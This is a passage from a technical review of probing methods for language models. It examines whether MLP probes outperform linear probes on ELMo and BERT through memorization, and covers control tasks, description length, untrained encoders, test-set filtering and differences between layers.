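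A small hidden layer limits memorization with almost no loss in tagging accuracy. With ten hidden units, MLP-1's control accuracy falls from 92.8 to 80.6, while its tagging accuracy falls only from 97.3 to 97.2. According to the table's caption, the linear probe also has a bottleneck of ten numbers. If so, the two probes have the same number of weights, yet the MLP scores 16.6 points higher on the control task. This would mean that the nonlinearity helps with memorization even when it adds no weights.

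Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found the same trade-off for MLP-2 on ELMo's first layer. Reducing the hidden layers from 500 units to 100 lowered tagging accuracy from 97.8% to 97.6% and control-task accuracy from 92.1% to 86.9%.

Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, didn't make the MLPs more selective on tagging. Their control accuracy rose by 0.6 points for MLP-1 and 0.9 for MLP-2. One reason may be that "Mary" has the same random label in the training and development sets, so learning that label helps a probe on new sentences too, unlike ordinary overfitting. Dropout also works by discouraging a network from relying on a few coordinates, which won't help much if ELMo spreads a word's identity over many of them. The linear and bilinear probes did memorize less with dropout, and the bilinear probe also became 1.4 points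 better at finding heads.

Hewitt and Liang also cut the training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. On tagging, this raised selectivity while accuracy on the real task stayed high, so the probes needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones. Part of the increase, though, arose because a smaller training set contains fewer word forms, which lowers the highest accuracy any probe can reach on the control task. On dependencies, cutting the data was of little use because it significantly reduced accuracy on the real task. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging selectivity but improved the MLPs' selectivity on dependencies.

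Weight decay worked best for dependencies, and it is also where the gap changes sign. With the settings Hewitt and Liang chose for selectivity, MLP-1 falls half a point behind the bilinear probe, while MLP-2 stays ahead by 1.8 points. (The text and the caption disagree on MLP-2's setting, which was either weight decay of 0.1 or hidden layers of 50 units.)

The chosen settings reflect the experimenters' judgment about how much accuracy to give up. For the bilinear probe, they chose weight decay, which gives a selectivity of 7.9, even though dropout gives 16.7 and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. So their claim that the chosen probes are always considerably more selective than probes with dropout is wrong for the bilinear probe. If each probe instead uses whichever of the three settings gives it the highest accuracy on the real task, the bilinear probe scores 91.0, MLP-1 scores 93.8 and MLP-2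 scores 94.7, so the MLPs lead by 2.8 and 3.7 points.

Similar settings also work on multilingual BERT. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) trained more than 10,000 configurations of tagging probes on the model in English, French and Spanish. Smaller probes generally had higher selectivity, and a small weight decay helped. Without weight decay, probes with a single hidden layer of 40 units did better.

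### Does the MLP memorize on the real task?

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain on tagging "may be explained by increased probe expressivity". The control task shows that this is possible, but a probe can only memorize on a control task. On real tagging, it can instead learn that vectors in a certain region belong to verbs, which takes less capacity and also works for new words.

Zhu and Rudzicz write a probe's error in a form that makes the limits of the inference clear. If q is the probe and p the true probability of each label given the vector, the probe's average loss is

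loss(q) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Only this term differs between two probes on the same vectors, so a lower loss for the MLP means only that its probabilities are closer to the true ones. The loss doesn't show whether the MLP got closer by using a nonlinear feature of the vector or by learning how "rental" is usually tagged.

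If memorization produced the gap, we would expect the MLP's lead on the real task to grow and shrink with its lead on the control. MLP-1's leads over the linear or bilinear probe are:

| Task and setting | Lead on the control | Lead on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging, default | 21.6 | 0.1 |
| Tagging, dropout | 26.1 | 0.4 |
| Tagging, very small probes | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Heads, default | 10.6 | 3.3 |
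| Heads, dropout | 19.4 | 3.4 |
| Heads, chosen for selectivity | 1.2 | −0.5 |

On tagging, MLP probes outperform linear probes by 17 to 26 points in memorization but by less than half a point on the real task, so extra capacity to memorize helps very little there. It could still account for all of that small lead.

The dependency results are mixed on whether memorization explains MLP-1's lead. Dropout nearly doubled the lead on the control task but barely changed it on the real task, which is evidence against memorization as the main source of the 3.3 points. With the settings chosen for selectivity, both leads disappeared, as expected if memorization mattered. But weight decay strong enough to stop MLP-1 from memorizing may also have stopped it from learning nonlinear features of syntax.

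The dependency control also tests a kind of memorization that is of little use for finding heads, because a word form rarely has its head in a fixed position. Certain word pairs do recur, such as "rental" and "equipment", and an MLP that sees both vectors could learn them. A control with one rule per word form doesn't measure this, so a better control would assign random labels to word pairs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different purpose. Its probes predict how likely a word is given the one or two words before it, and its controls assign random values to those word pairs and triples.

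Voita and Titov's results suggest that MLPs don't solve tagging mainly by memorizing a word list. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit both a probe and the labels, so a probe that relies on a long list of exceptions needs many bits even if it is accurate. With 500 hidden units, the real tags took about 84,000 bits and the control labels 470,000. A probe that treated the real tags as an arbitrary list would need far more than 84,000. But this is evidence about most of the tags, and the accuracy gap between MLP and linear probes comes from only a fraction of a percent of them.

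Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, tested for memorization on real tags. They object that control tasks change the data, and that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns when the data contain them. Their method keeps the real labels:

1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves, and train the probe on one of them.
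2. Call a word "seen" if it occurs only in the half used for training, and "unseen" if it occurs only in the other half.
3. Compare the probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words in the test set.

Because the split is random, the seen and unseen words should be equally common and equally hard, so any advantage on seen words must come from training on them. Rosa and colleagues ran this test on universal part-of-speech tags in Czech, using vectors from a Czech-to-English translation model. Their MLP had one hidden layer of 512 units, and they repeated each experiment ten times. The table's two gap columns are calculated from their accuracies.

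| Training sentences | Linear, seen | Linear, unseen | MLP, seen | MLP, unseen | Gap, seen | Gap, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 95.5 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

With 30,000 sentences, the MLP leads by 1.9 points on seen words and 0.2 on unseen words, so about 1.7 of the 1.9 points depend on having seen the word before. The 0.2-point lead on unseen words is smaller than the standard deviations across the ten runs (0.4 for the linear probe and 0.7 for the MLP), so it may be zero. With 50 sentences, most of the MLP's lead carries over to unseen words. The linear probe seems to need more data to learn the same general pattern, and once it has that data, the MLP's remaining advantage comes mostly from memorizing words.

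On the translation model's context-free word vectors, by contrast, the MLP with 30,000 sentences beats the linear probe by 4.9 points on seen words and 6.2 on unseen ones. Memorization can't produce a lead on words absent from training, so the MLP must be using a nonlinear pattern in these vectors. This agrees with the footnote by Qian and colleagues, whose nonlinear probe did better on context-free vectors when no test word occurred in training.

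The Czech experiment measures rare words almost exclusively, because a word that occurs in n training sentences lands entirely in one particular half with a probability of about (1/2)ⁿ. That is about 3% for a word in five sentences and 0.1% for a word in ten. Common words, however, make up most of the text and therefore most of a tagging score. The experiment also covers just one language and one translation model. It can't show how much of the 0.1-point gap on ELMo is memorization, but it's better evidence on the question than the control tasks are.

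### What selectivity measures

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks that only the probe itself could learn, so control accuracy should depend mostly on the probe and little on the vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same tagging control on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.6 on the trained model to 45.7 on the random one, and the linear probe's fell from 48.8 to 35.8. The probes had the same capacity in both cases, so control accuracy must also depend on how easily a probe can recognize a word from its vector.

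Li and colleagues got conflicting results with a third kind of probe, prompting. Instead of training a classifier, they trained a sequence of vectors to place before the sentence so that GPT-2 itself produced the label. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three probes on the trained model, which should mean that it learns the most on its own, but it also did worst at real tagging on the random model, which should mean that it learns the least. Both tests indicated that the linear probe learns less on its own than the MLP.

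Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. On ELMo's first layer, selectivity for dependencies ranges from −0.7 with a default MLP-1 to 16.7 with a bilinear probe and dropout, so it can't be a property of the vectors alone. Recent descriptions of it often go too far. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Wang and colleagues, who use selectivity to track part of speech, dependencies and entities during the training of the Pythia language models, treat it as the score that remains after discounting memorization. But subtracting control accuracy removes everything the probe could have memorized, including the many cases where it predicted the real label correctly without memorizing it.

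One alternative is to keep any word form from occurring in both the training and the test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses this method with a linear probe and argues that control tasks don't apply to its setup. Every test word is then new, so a probe could do no better than guessing on a control task. The method is harder to use for tagging whole sentences, because ordinary sentences share most of their words.

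Another alternative is to give the probe the word's identity for free. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a word's context-free vector B joined to its contextual vector h, and a second probe on B joined to zeros:

conditional performance = performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

Both probes have access to the word's identity, so the difference between them measures only what h adds. Repeating this comparison with linear and MLP probes would show how much of the gap between the two types remains when both can easily identify the word. Hewitt and colleagues used only linear probes.

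### The dispute over penalizing memorization

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues question whether memorization is a fault in a probe. They argue that learning a language involves memorizing many words, so favouring probes that memorize poorly penalizes part of knowing a language. They also object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, which has no learned weights and guesses the most common label for new words.

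Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe, whatever its selectivity. Hewitt and Liang took the MLP's mistakes on company names ending in -s as evidence that a less selective probe is less faithful to the language model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer mistakes overall, so the linear probe gives the more misleading picture. On tagging, that reply depends on the MLP's lead of 0.1 points.

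Their point about speakers is fair, but it matters where the memorized knowledge comes from. Suppose an MLP learns from the treebank that "rental" before a noun is an adjective. Its correct answers show that the vector identifies the word "rental", but the link to adjectives comes from the human annotators. A linear probe that correctly labels adjectives absent from its training data is much better evidence that the language model itself groups adjectives together.

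Some of the strongest criticism of choosing the most accurate probe comes from *Pareto Probing*, a later paper with the same first author. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this approach reveals nothing about the vectors and amounts to ordinary work on building taggers. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and plain versions contain the same information about the document's topic, but the plain version is more useful. A measure that gives both the same score doesn't capture what a language model does to make information accessible. They treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the information, so a gap between two kinds of probe compares two such hypotheses.

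*Pareto Probing* also shows that choosing the simplest probe doesn't work. A one-hot vector is all zeros except for a single 1 that identifies the word form, so a linear probe on one-hot vectors is a lookup table. For English, a dictionary that gives each word a label based on the training data gets 86% of universal part-of-speech tags right. When Pimentel and colleagues kept linear probes very simple, one-hot vectors outperformed BERT representations. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, context-free vectors beat BERT on tagging at every level of probe complexity they tried. A preference for simple probes can therefore reward the reliance on word identity that control tasks are meant to expose.

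"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) reports accuracy at many levels of probe complexity instead of picking one probe. It measures complexity by shuffling labels across word occurrences and recording how well the probe fits them on its training data. The shuffled labels follow no rule, so they are a purer test of memorization than Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Those stay the same for each word form, so a probe can learn them once and apply them to new sentences.

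Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two camps are closer than they appear. They show mathematically that selectivity should favor nearly the same probes as Pimentel and colleagues' baseline, which compares a contextual vector with a context-free one. Their experiments support this only weakly. The rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because accuracy and loss, two versions of the same criterion, correlate about as weakly.

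For tagging on ELMo, the way probe settings are chosen barely changes the measured gap. MLP-1 leads the linear probe by 0.3 points when each probe uses the most accurate of its three settings, and by 0.2 when the settings are chosen for selectivity. For dependencies, the choice determines which probe does better, since MLP-1 leads by 2.8 points with the most accurate settings but trails by 0.5 with those chosen for selectivity.

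## Untrained encoders and repeated test items

Control tasks replace the real labels with random ones, but two other kinds of experiment keep the real labels. The first trains probes on vectors from an untrained encoder, which carry word identity but no learned grammar. The second deletes the test items that a probe could answer by recalling its training data, and checks whether the gap between the MLP and the linear probe shrinks. On trained BERT, the gap doesn't shrink for semantic roles or Penn Treebank dependencies, so there is little sign that recall of exact training items produces it. But the MLP also beats the linear probe by 9 to 17 points on tagging, dependencies and roles when BERT is untrained, so a large gap doesn't require the language model to have learned any grammar.

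### What a probe can get from an untrained encoder

An untrained encoder has a language model's architecture but random weights. It still gives each word form its own random vector and mixes in the vectors of the surrounding words in a fixed way, so its output depends mostly on the word it is processing and less on the words nearby. A probe that does well on these vectors must have learned the link between words and labels during its own training.

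Much of a probe's performance can come from word identity alone. In their study of mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues trained deep MLP probes on one-hot vectors, which identify only the word form. For English, these vectors removed 82% of the uncertainty about a word's tag, and multilingual BERT removed 94%. For the relation between a word and its head, the figures were 70% and 90%.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested how much an MLP probe gains from an untrained network. They trained recurrent networks on language modelling, translation and two other tasks, froze them, and compared them with an untrained network of the same kind. The probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted Penn Treebank tags and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours (for example,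 as a verb that needs a subject on its left and an object on its right).

They also trained the probe on 10% and 1% of the sentences. The table shows the probe's accuracy on each network's first recurrent layer. The trained network is a language model that reads in both directions. The lookup table assigns each word its most frequent label in the training data.

| Task | Probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained network |
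|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the training data, the untrained network is only 3 points behind the trained one on tags. With 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, it is 20 points behind and does worse than the lookup table.

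Zhang and Bowman suggest that the MLP identifies the neighbouring words from the untrained vector and memorizes which labels go with which combinations. This takes many examples because there are so many combinations. To test this, they trained MLPs to predict a neighbouring word from a single vector, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The MLPs predicted better from the untrained networks' vectors than from those of any trained network. The trained networks' vectors are better for tagging even though neighbouring words are harder to predict from them, which is good evidence that training gives the vectors something beyond word identity.

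Memorizing single words is easier. Each word has a fixed random vector in the untrained network's bottom layer, and the MLP trained on all the data scored 90.2 there. The lookup table scored almost exactly the same, so the MLP had in effect learned the table.

Zhang and Bowman didn't train a linear probe, so their results show what an MLP can do by recall but not how much worse a linear probe would do.

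### Description length

Cutting the training data separates trained encoders from untrained ones, but the experimenter has to decide how much to cut. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid that choice by counting the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. One of their two methods, the online code, works like this:

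1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
2. Sender and receiver each train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 0.5 costs one bit and a label with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014.
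4. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels have been sent. The blocks double in size, more or less, each time.

The total is

bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs few examples makes the labels cheap early on, so the total is small.

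Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which they had replaced all the weights above the embedding layer with random matrices. The copy keeps ELMo's trained embedding layer, so it is not completely untrained. Their probe was the edge-probing MLP, and these are the results for the first recurrent layer:

| Task | Accuracy, random copy | Accuracy, trained | Kilobits, random copy | Kilobits, trained |
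|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging (OntoNotes) | 95.7 | 97.8 | 294 | 192 |
| Naming dependencies | 90.3 | 94.0 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 95.0 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 84.4 | 91.9 | 365 | 212 |

Voita and Titov argue that description length separates trained from random encoders and that accuracy hardly does. Their results support this only if one compares accuracies in percentage points. The random copy needs 53% more bits than the trained ELMo on tagging and 72% more on roles, but it also makes almost twice as many errors on both tasks (4.3% against 2.2% on tagging).

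Description length is more useful than accuracy for detecting memorization. On ELMo's embedding layer, the default MLP-2 scored 96.3 on the tagging control task, which uses random labels, and only 93.7 on real tagging, because the vector identifies the word exactly but doesn't show which tag the word has in a given sentence. However, the random labels took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real tags. Across ten MLP settings on this layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the control labels needed more bits in all ten.

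In Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo's first recurrent layer, sending the real tags took fewer bits with MLP-1 than with MLP-2 at every width from 50 to 1,000 units (88,000 against 96,000 at 1,000 units), so the second hidden layer lengthened the code. They didn't compute the code length for a linear probe, which would have shown whether the first hidden layer shortens it.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is inherently better than accuracy for comparing encoders. They rely on a standard approximation, (p/2) log n, for the description length of a model with p weights fitted to n examples. This doesn't depend on the vectors, so it would be the same for two encoders probed with the same model. But the total also includes the description length of the labels, which depends on how well the probe fits each encoder's vectors. The approximation also assumes far more examples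 than weights, whereas Voita and Titov's default MLP-2 for the Penn Treebank has about two million weights and 950,028 training words. The objection is stronger for linear probes, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they don't intend it as a general criticism of the method.

### Linear and MLP probes on an untrained BERT

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained both probes on BERT and RoBERTa and on untrained copies of them, so the gaps can be compared directly. The accuracies below come from the same calculation as those for the trained models. The gaps are calculated from unrounded accuracies.

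| Task and test set | Untrained, linear | Untrained, MLP | Untrained gap | Trained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, Penn Treebank | 66.0 | 82.9 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| Dependency prediction, Penn Treebank | 66.3 | 82.2 | 15.9 | 21.1 |
| Naming dependencies, Penn Treebank | 52.6 | 65.2 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 51.0 | 59.8 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| Entities, OntoNotes | 50.7 | 59.7 | 9.0 | −3.6 |
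| Entities, CoNLL-2003 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The untrained gap does not measure how much of the trained gap comes from recall, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate the rest. For tagging, the subtraction would leave a gap of −16.5 points. On untrained vectors, a probe has to recall words, and the MLP does this much better than the linear probe. On trained vectors, words with the same tag already lie close together, so even a linear probe can tag 97% of them correctly, and most of what the MLP could recall would only repeat answers that both probes already get right.

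This is also why the tiny tagging gap on trained BERT doesn't contradict the control-task results. The MLP's lead on the control task and the 16.8-point gap on untrained BERT both show how well the MLP can recall words when there is no easier way to find the answer, but not how often it does so when the vectors make an easier way available.

Neither probe recalls words perfectly on untrained BERT. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* that a tagger that always picks a word's most frequent tag scores about 92% on Wall Street Journal text. The MLP scores 9 points less than that and the linear probe 26 points less. Zhang and Bowman's MLP scored 93.7 on an untrained recurrent network, but they trained the MLP until its development score stopped improving. The BERT probes had three passes over the data, which may be too few to learn a word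 list from the top layer of an untrained BERT, so part of the 16.8-point gap between them may reflect how quickly each probe learns.

The dependency results are the most informative for interpreting the gap. Training BERT raises the linear probe's accuracy on dependency prediction by only 2.6 points, from 66.3 to 68.9. The linear probe mostly learns which words tend to have dependents, and an untrained encoder is nearly as good for that. The MLP gains 7.8 points from training, but it already leads the linear probe by 15.9 points on the untrained encoder, so most of its lead on trained BERT can arise without any learned grammar. The MLP can learn which kinds of words go together, such as "the" and a noun. It may also use word order, because BERT adds a vector for each position, and even random position vectors could help a probe judge how far apart two words are.

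On OntoNotes entities, the MLP scores 3.6 points below the linear probe on trained BERT but 9.0 points above it on the untrained copy, with the same training spans and settings. The dataset and learning rate alone therefore can't explain why the MLP does badly on the trained vectors, and the cause remains unclear.

### Removing repeated items from the test set

Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filter, Mem-Exact, removes test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. If "Google" always has the label ORG in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test set without using its context. They report that such items make up 97% of the Penn Treebank tagging test set, 68% of its dependency-prediction pairs and 32% of OntoNotes semantic-role pairs. They trained the probes on the full training data and filtered only the test set.

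The 97% can't be right under that definition. According to Jurafsky and Martin, only 45% of the words in running Wall Street Journal text belong to word forms that always have the same tag, since common words like "that" and "back" have several. Also, if 97% of the test words had a single tag in training, choosing tags by their training frequencies would almost always be right, but the paper gives 42% for a filter based on that method. The tagging filter probably removed nearly every word form that occurs in the training data, whatever its tags, which would leave mostly words the probe had never seen.

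These are the gaps on BERT before and after filtering, in percentage points:

| Task and test set | Items removed | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, Penn Treebank | 97% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 24.1 |
| Tagging, English Web Treebank | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Tagging, OntoNotes | 98% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| Dependency prediction, Penn Treebank | 68% | 21.1 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
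| Dependency prediction, English Web Treebank | 42% | 14.0 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Naming dependencies, Penn Treebank | 62% | 6.6 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 32% | 11.4 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Entities, CoNLL-2003 | 87% | 0.1 | −1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

If the MLP's lead came mainly from recalling training items, it should shrink when those items are removed from the test set. On trained BERT, the lead instead grows by about a point for roles and for dependency prediction on the Penn Treebank. It shrinks by 1.3 points for dependency prediction on the English Web Treebank, a small change relative to the 14-point lead there.

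For roles, the numbers also allow a rough upper limit on recall. If s is the share of items removed, the accuracy on the removed items is

(full accuracy − (1 − s) × filtered accuracy) / s

which gives these results for BERT:

| Verb-argument pairs | Share of test set | Linear | MLP | Gap | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter | 32% | 84.9 | 93.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
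| Left in the test set | 68% | 67.8 | 80.3 | 12.5 | 39% |

The repeated pairs contribute 0.32 × 9.0, or about 2.9 points, to the overall gap of 11.4. Even if the MLP's entire lead on those pairs came from recall, that would explain only about a quarter of the gap. The true figure is probably lower, because the MLP's lead is larger on the other pairs, where it can't repeat a memorized answer. However, the MLP fixes a larger share of the linear probe's errors on the repeated pairs than on the others, which could be a sign of recall or could just mean that the repeated pairs are easier.

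The same calculation is less useful for dependency prediction. The gap is 20.6 points on the removed pairs and 22.3 on the rest, so it is about the same whether or not the probe has seen the pair. But the filter removes 68% of the pairs, so recall could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and that limit is too high to rule out much.

For tagging on trained BERT, we can't determine from the filtered results how much of the gap comes from recall. The filter leaves about 1,640 of the 56,684 words in the Penn Treebank test set. The 1.0-point gap on those words amounts to 16 words, and its standard error is about 1.3 points if the two probes' errors are independent. Nearly all of the MLP's original lead of some 190 words was on words that the filter removed, but those make up 97% of the test set, so most of the lead would fall on them whatever its cause.

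The filtered scores help explain the negative tagging gap for RoBERTa on OntoNotes, because the MLP leads by 0.9 points on the filtered set. The linear probe's accuracy on the full set depends on the printed drop of 14.9%. If this were a misprint for 13.9%, the MLP would lead by 0.7 points on the full set, in line with the other tagging sets.

### What the filter leaves in

On untrained BERT, filtering out repeated test items widens the MLP's tagging lead over the linear probe from 17 to 24 points on the Penn Treebank, but cuts it by almost half on the other two tagging sets. The MLP still tags 49% of the remaining Penn Treebank words correctly, compared with 25% for the linear probe. If the remaining items could not be answered from memory, both probes should have dropped towards guessing and the gap should have shrunk on all three sets.

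One possible reason is that the filter compares whole words, while BERT splits rare words into pieces. A probe can learn from other words that a final "-s" piece often marks a plural noun, then apply this to a word it has never seen. Neighbouring words could also help, as they did in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. In both cases, the probe would still be using what it memorized about word forms, but not about the tested word itself.

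The filter misses more recall when an item is a pair, because it removes only repeated pairs and not repeated words. Suppose "gave" appears with the argument "a speech" in the training data and with "a warning" in the test set. The second pair is new, so the filter keeps it. But a probe that has learned that "gave" followed by a phrase starting with "a" usually means ARG1 can label it correctly without any knowledge of roles from BERT. In dependency prediction, a probe can likewise reject many new pairs by recalling which words are almost never heads. The upper limit of a quarter for roles therefore applies only to recall of exact pairs, and the MLP could gain much more from what it has learned about individual verbs and arguments.

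Removing every test pair that contains a familiar word would solve this problem, but it would leave few pairs, and those would consist of rare words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* objects to any test on unseen words alone because such words are not representative of the language. The same objection applies to the filtered tagging sets. Accuracy falls after filtering, but we can't tell how much of the drop occurs because the probe can no longer recall words and how much because the remaining words are harder to tag. The paper avoids this problem for single words by comparing seen and unseen words that are equally common. The same comparison, applied to both words of a pair, could show how much of the gap on roles and dependencies depends on familiar words.

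## Differences between layers in ELMo and BERT

The gap between MLP and linear probes depends on the layer as well as the task. On ELMo, the gap is smallest at layer 1, where both probes are also most accurate. On BERT, most researchers have compared layers with only one kind of probe, so we know much more about where accuracy peaks than about where the gap is largest.

### Both probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their default probes on ELMo's two recurrent layers and on an untrained baseline. The baseline keeps ELMo's trained bottom layer, which builds word vectors from letters, and passes those vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. The simpler probe is linear for tagging and bilinear for finding heads.

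| Task | Vectors | Linear or bilinear | MLP-1 | Gap | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Untrained | 96.3 | 97.1 | 0.8 | 22% |
| | Layer 1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 0.1 | 4% |
| | Layer 2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Finding heads | Untrained | 79.9 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 33% |
| | Layer 1 | 89.7 | 92.5 | 2.8 | 27% |
| | Layer 2 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 5.0 | 32% |

For heads, the MLP's lead in points over the bilinear probe more than doubles from layer 1 to the untrained baseline, mainly because the bilinear probe makes more errors on the baseline. The MLP fixes roughly three in ten of the bilinear probe's errors on all three sets of vectors.

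For tagging, the share varies much more, from 4% to 22%. As on BERT, the hidden layer helps most when the vectors are untrained.

The 0.3-point difference between the tagging gaps on layers 1 and 2 is uncertain. Rounding could account for up to 0.2 points of it, and even 0.3 points is less than two standard errors if the probes' errors are independent. The differences for heads are much more certain. Hewitt and Liang's two reports of the layer 1 gap differ by half a point (3.3 and 2.8), while the gaps on the other two sets of vectors are at least 1.7 points larger than either.

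### Why layer 1 is more accurate and layer 2 more selective

Subtracting the printed selectivities from the accuracies gives each probe's accuracy on the control task, with its random labels.

| Task | Vectors | Control, linear or bilinear | Control, MLP-1 | Selectivity, linear or bilinear | Selectivity, MLP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Untrained | 75.7 | 95.5 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| | Layer 1 | 71.2 | 92.8 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
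| | Layer 2 | 65.2 | 88.2 | 31.4 | 8.8 |
| Finding heads | Untrained | 84.2 | 95.5 | −4.3 | −9.0 |
| | Layer 1 | 83.0 | 93.5 | 6.7 | −1.0 |
| | Layer 2 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 6.2 | 1.4 |

From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear tagging probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags but by 6.0 points on random ones, so its selectivity rises by 5.4 points.

Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors at the bottom of the network. The control accuracies fit this, since for every probe they fall from the untrained baseline to layer 1 and again to layer 2. A word's identity is a strong clue to its tag, so the extra 0.6 points for a probe on layer 1 could come from easier access to word identity, and layer 2 might represent part of speech just as well.

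The same reasoning applies to the untrained baseline. An MLP scores 97.0 on layer 2 and 97.1 on the baseline, but it recognizes words less easily on layer 2. To do equally well there, it must be using something that the language model learned, so the similar scores don't show that layer 2 has learned nothing about part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as consistently more selective than layer 1 across all probes and both tasks, but their table has one exception. The bilinear probe's selectivity for heads falls from 6.7 on layer 1 to 6.2 on layer 2, because its accuracy drops more on real heads than on the control. The MLP's selectivity for heads does rise, from −1.0 to 1.4.

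The MLP's extra capacity to memorize can't by itself explain why its lead over the linear probe changes between layers, because that capacity hardly depends on the layer. On the tagging control, MLP-1 leads the linear probe by 19.8 points on the untrained baseline, 21.6 on layer 1 and 23.0 on layer 2. Its lead on real tags is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, which doesn't follow the same pattern. For heads, the control lead stays between 9.8 and 11.3 points, while the real lead ranges from 2.8 to 6.6. The MLP may still use more of its capacity to memorize on layers where other evidence is harder to read.

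### When the choice of probe changes the ranking

Suppose layer A has a lower linear accuracy than layer B. An MLP reverses their order if

gap(A) − gap(B) > linear accuracy(B) − linear accuracy(A)

An MLP probe reverses the ranking of two layers only if its extra gain on the weaker layer exceeds the linear probe's difference between the layers. For tagging on ELMo's two trained layers, the extra gain is 0.3 and the difference is 0.6, so layer 1 stays ahead with both probes. It also stays ahead for heads, where the figures are 2.2 and 5.2.

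On tagging, whether layer 2 beats the untrained baseline depends on the probe. Layer 2 leads by 0.3 points with a linear probe, but switching to an MLP improves the baseline by 0.4 points more than layer 2, which puts the baseline ahead by 0.1. That lead is too small to trust, so the safer reading is that the MLP erases the difference. The small benefit of training at layer 2 therefore appears only with the linear probe.

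The three sets of vectors also differ less in accuracy with the MLP. On tagging, the best and worst differ by 0.9 points with the linear probe and 0.3 with the MLP. On heads, they differ by 9.8 points with the bilinear probe and 6.0 with the MLP. BERT has 12 or 24 layers, and neighbouring layers often have very similar accuracies, so a small change in the gap between probes could move the best layer by several places. The best layer can also depend on the measure. On tagging, layer 1 of ELMo has the highest accuracy, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity.

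### What a layer adds beyond the word itself

If word identity confounds the comparison between layers, one remedy is to give it to the probe at every layer. Hewitt and colleagues did this with conditional probing, which measures only what a layer adds to the context-free word vector. The more common method, baselined probing, trains one probe on the layer and another on the word vector, then subtracts the second score from the first. If a layer lacks some of the information in the word vector, that lowers its score under baselined probing but not under conditional probing.

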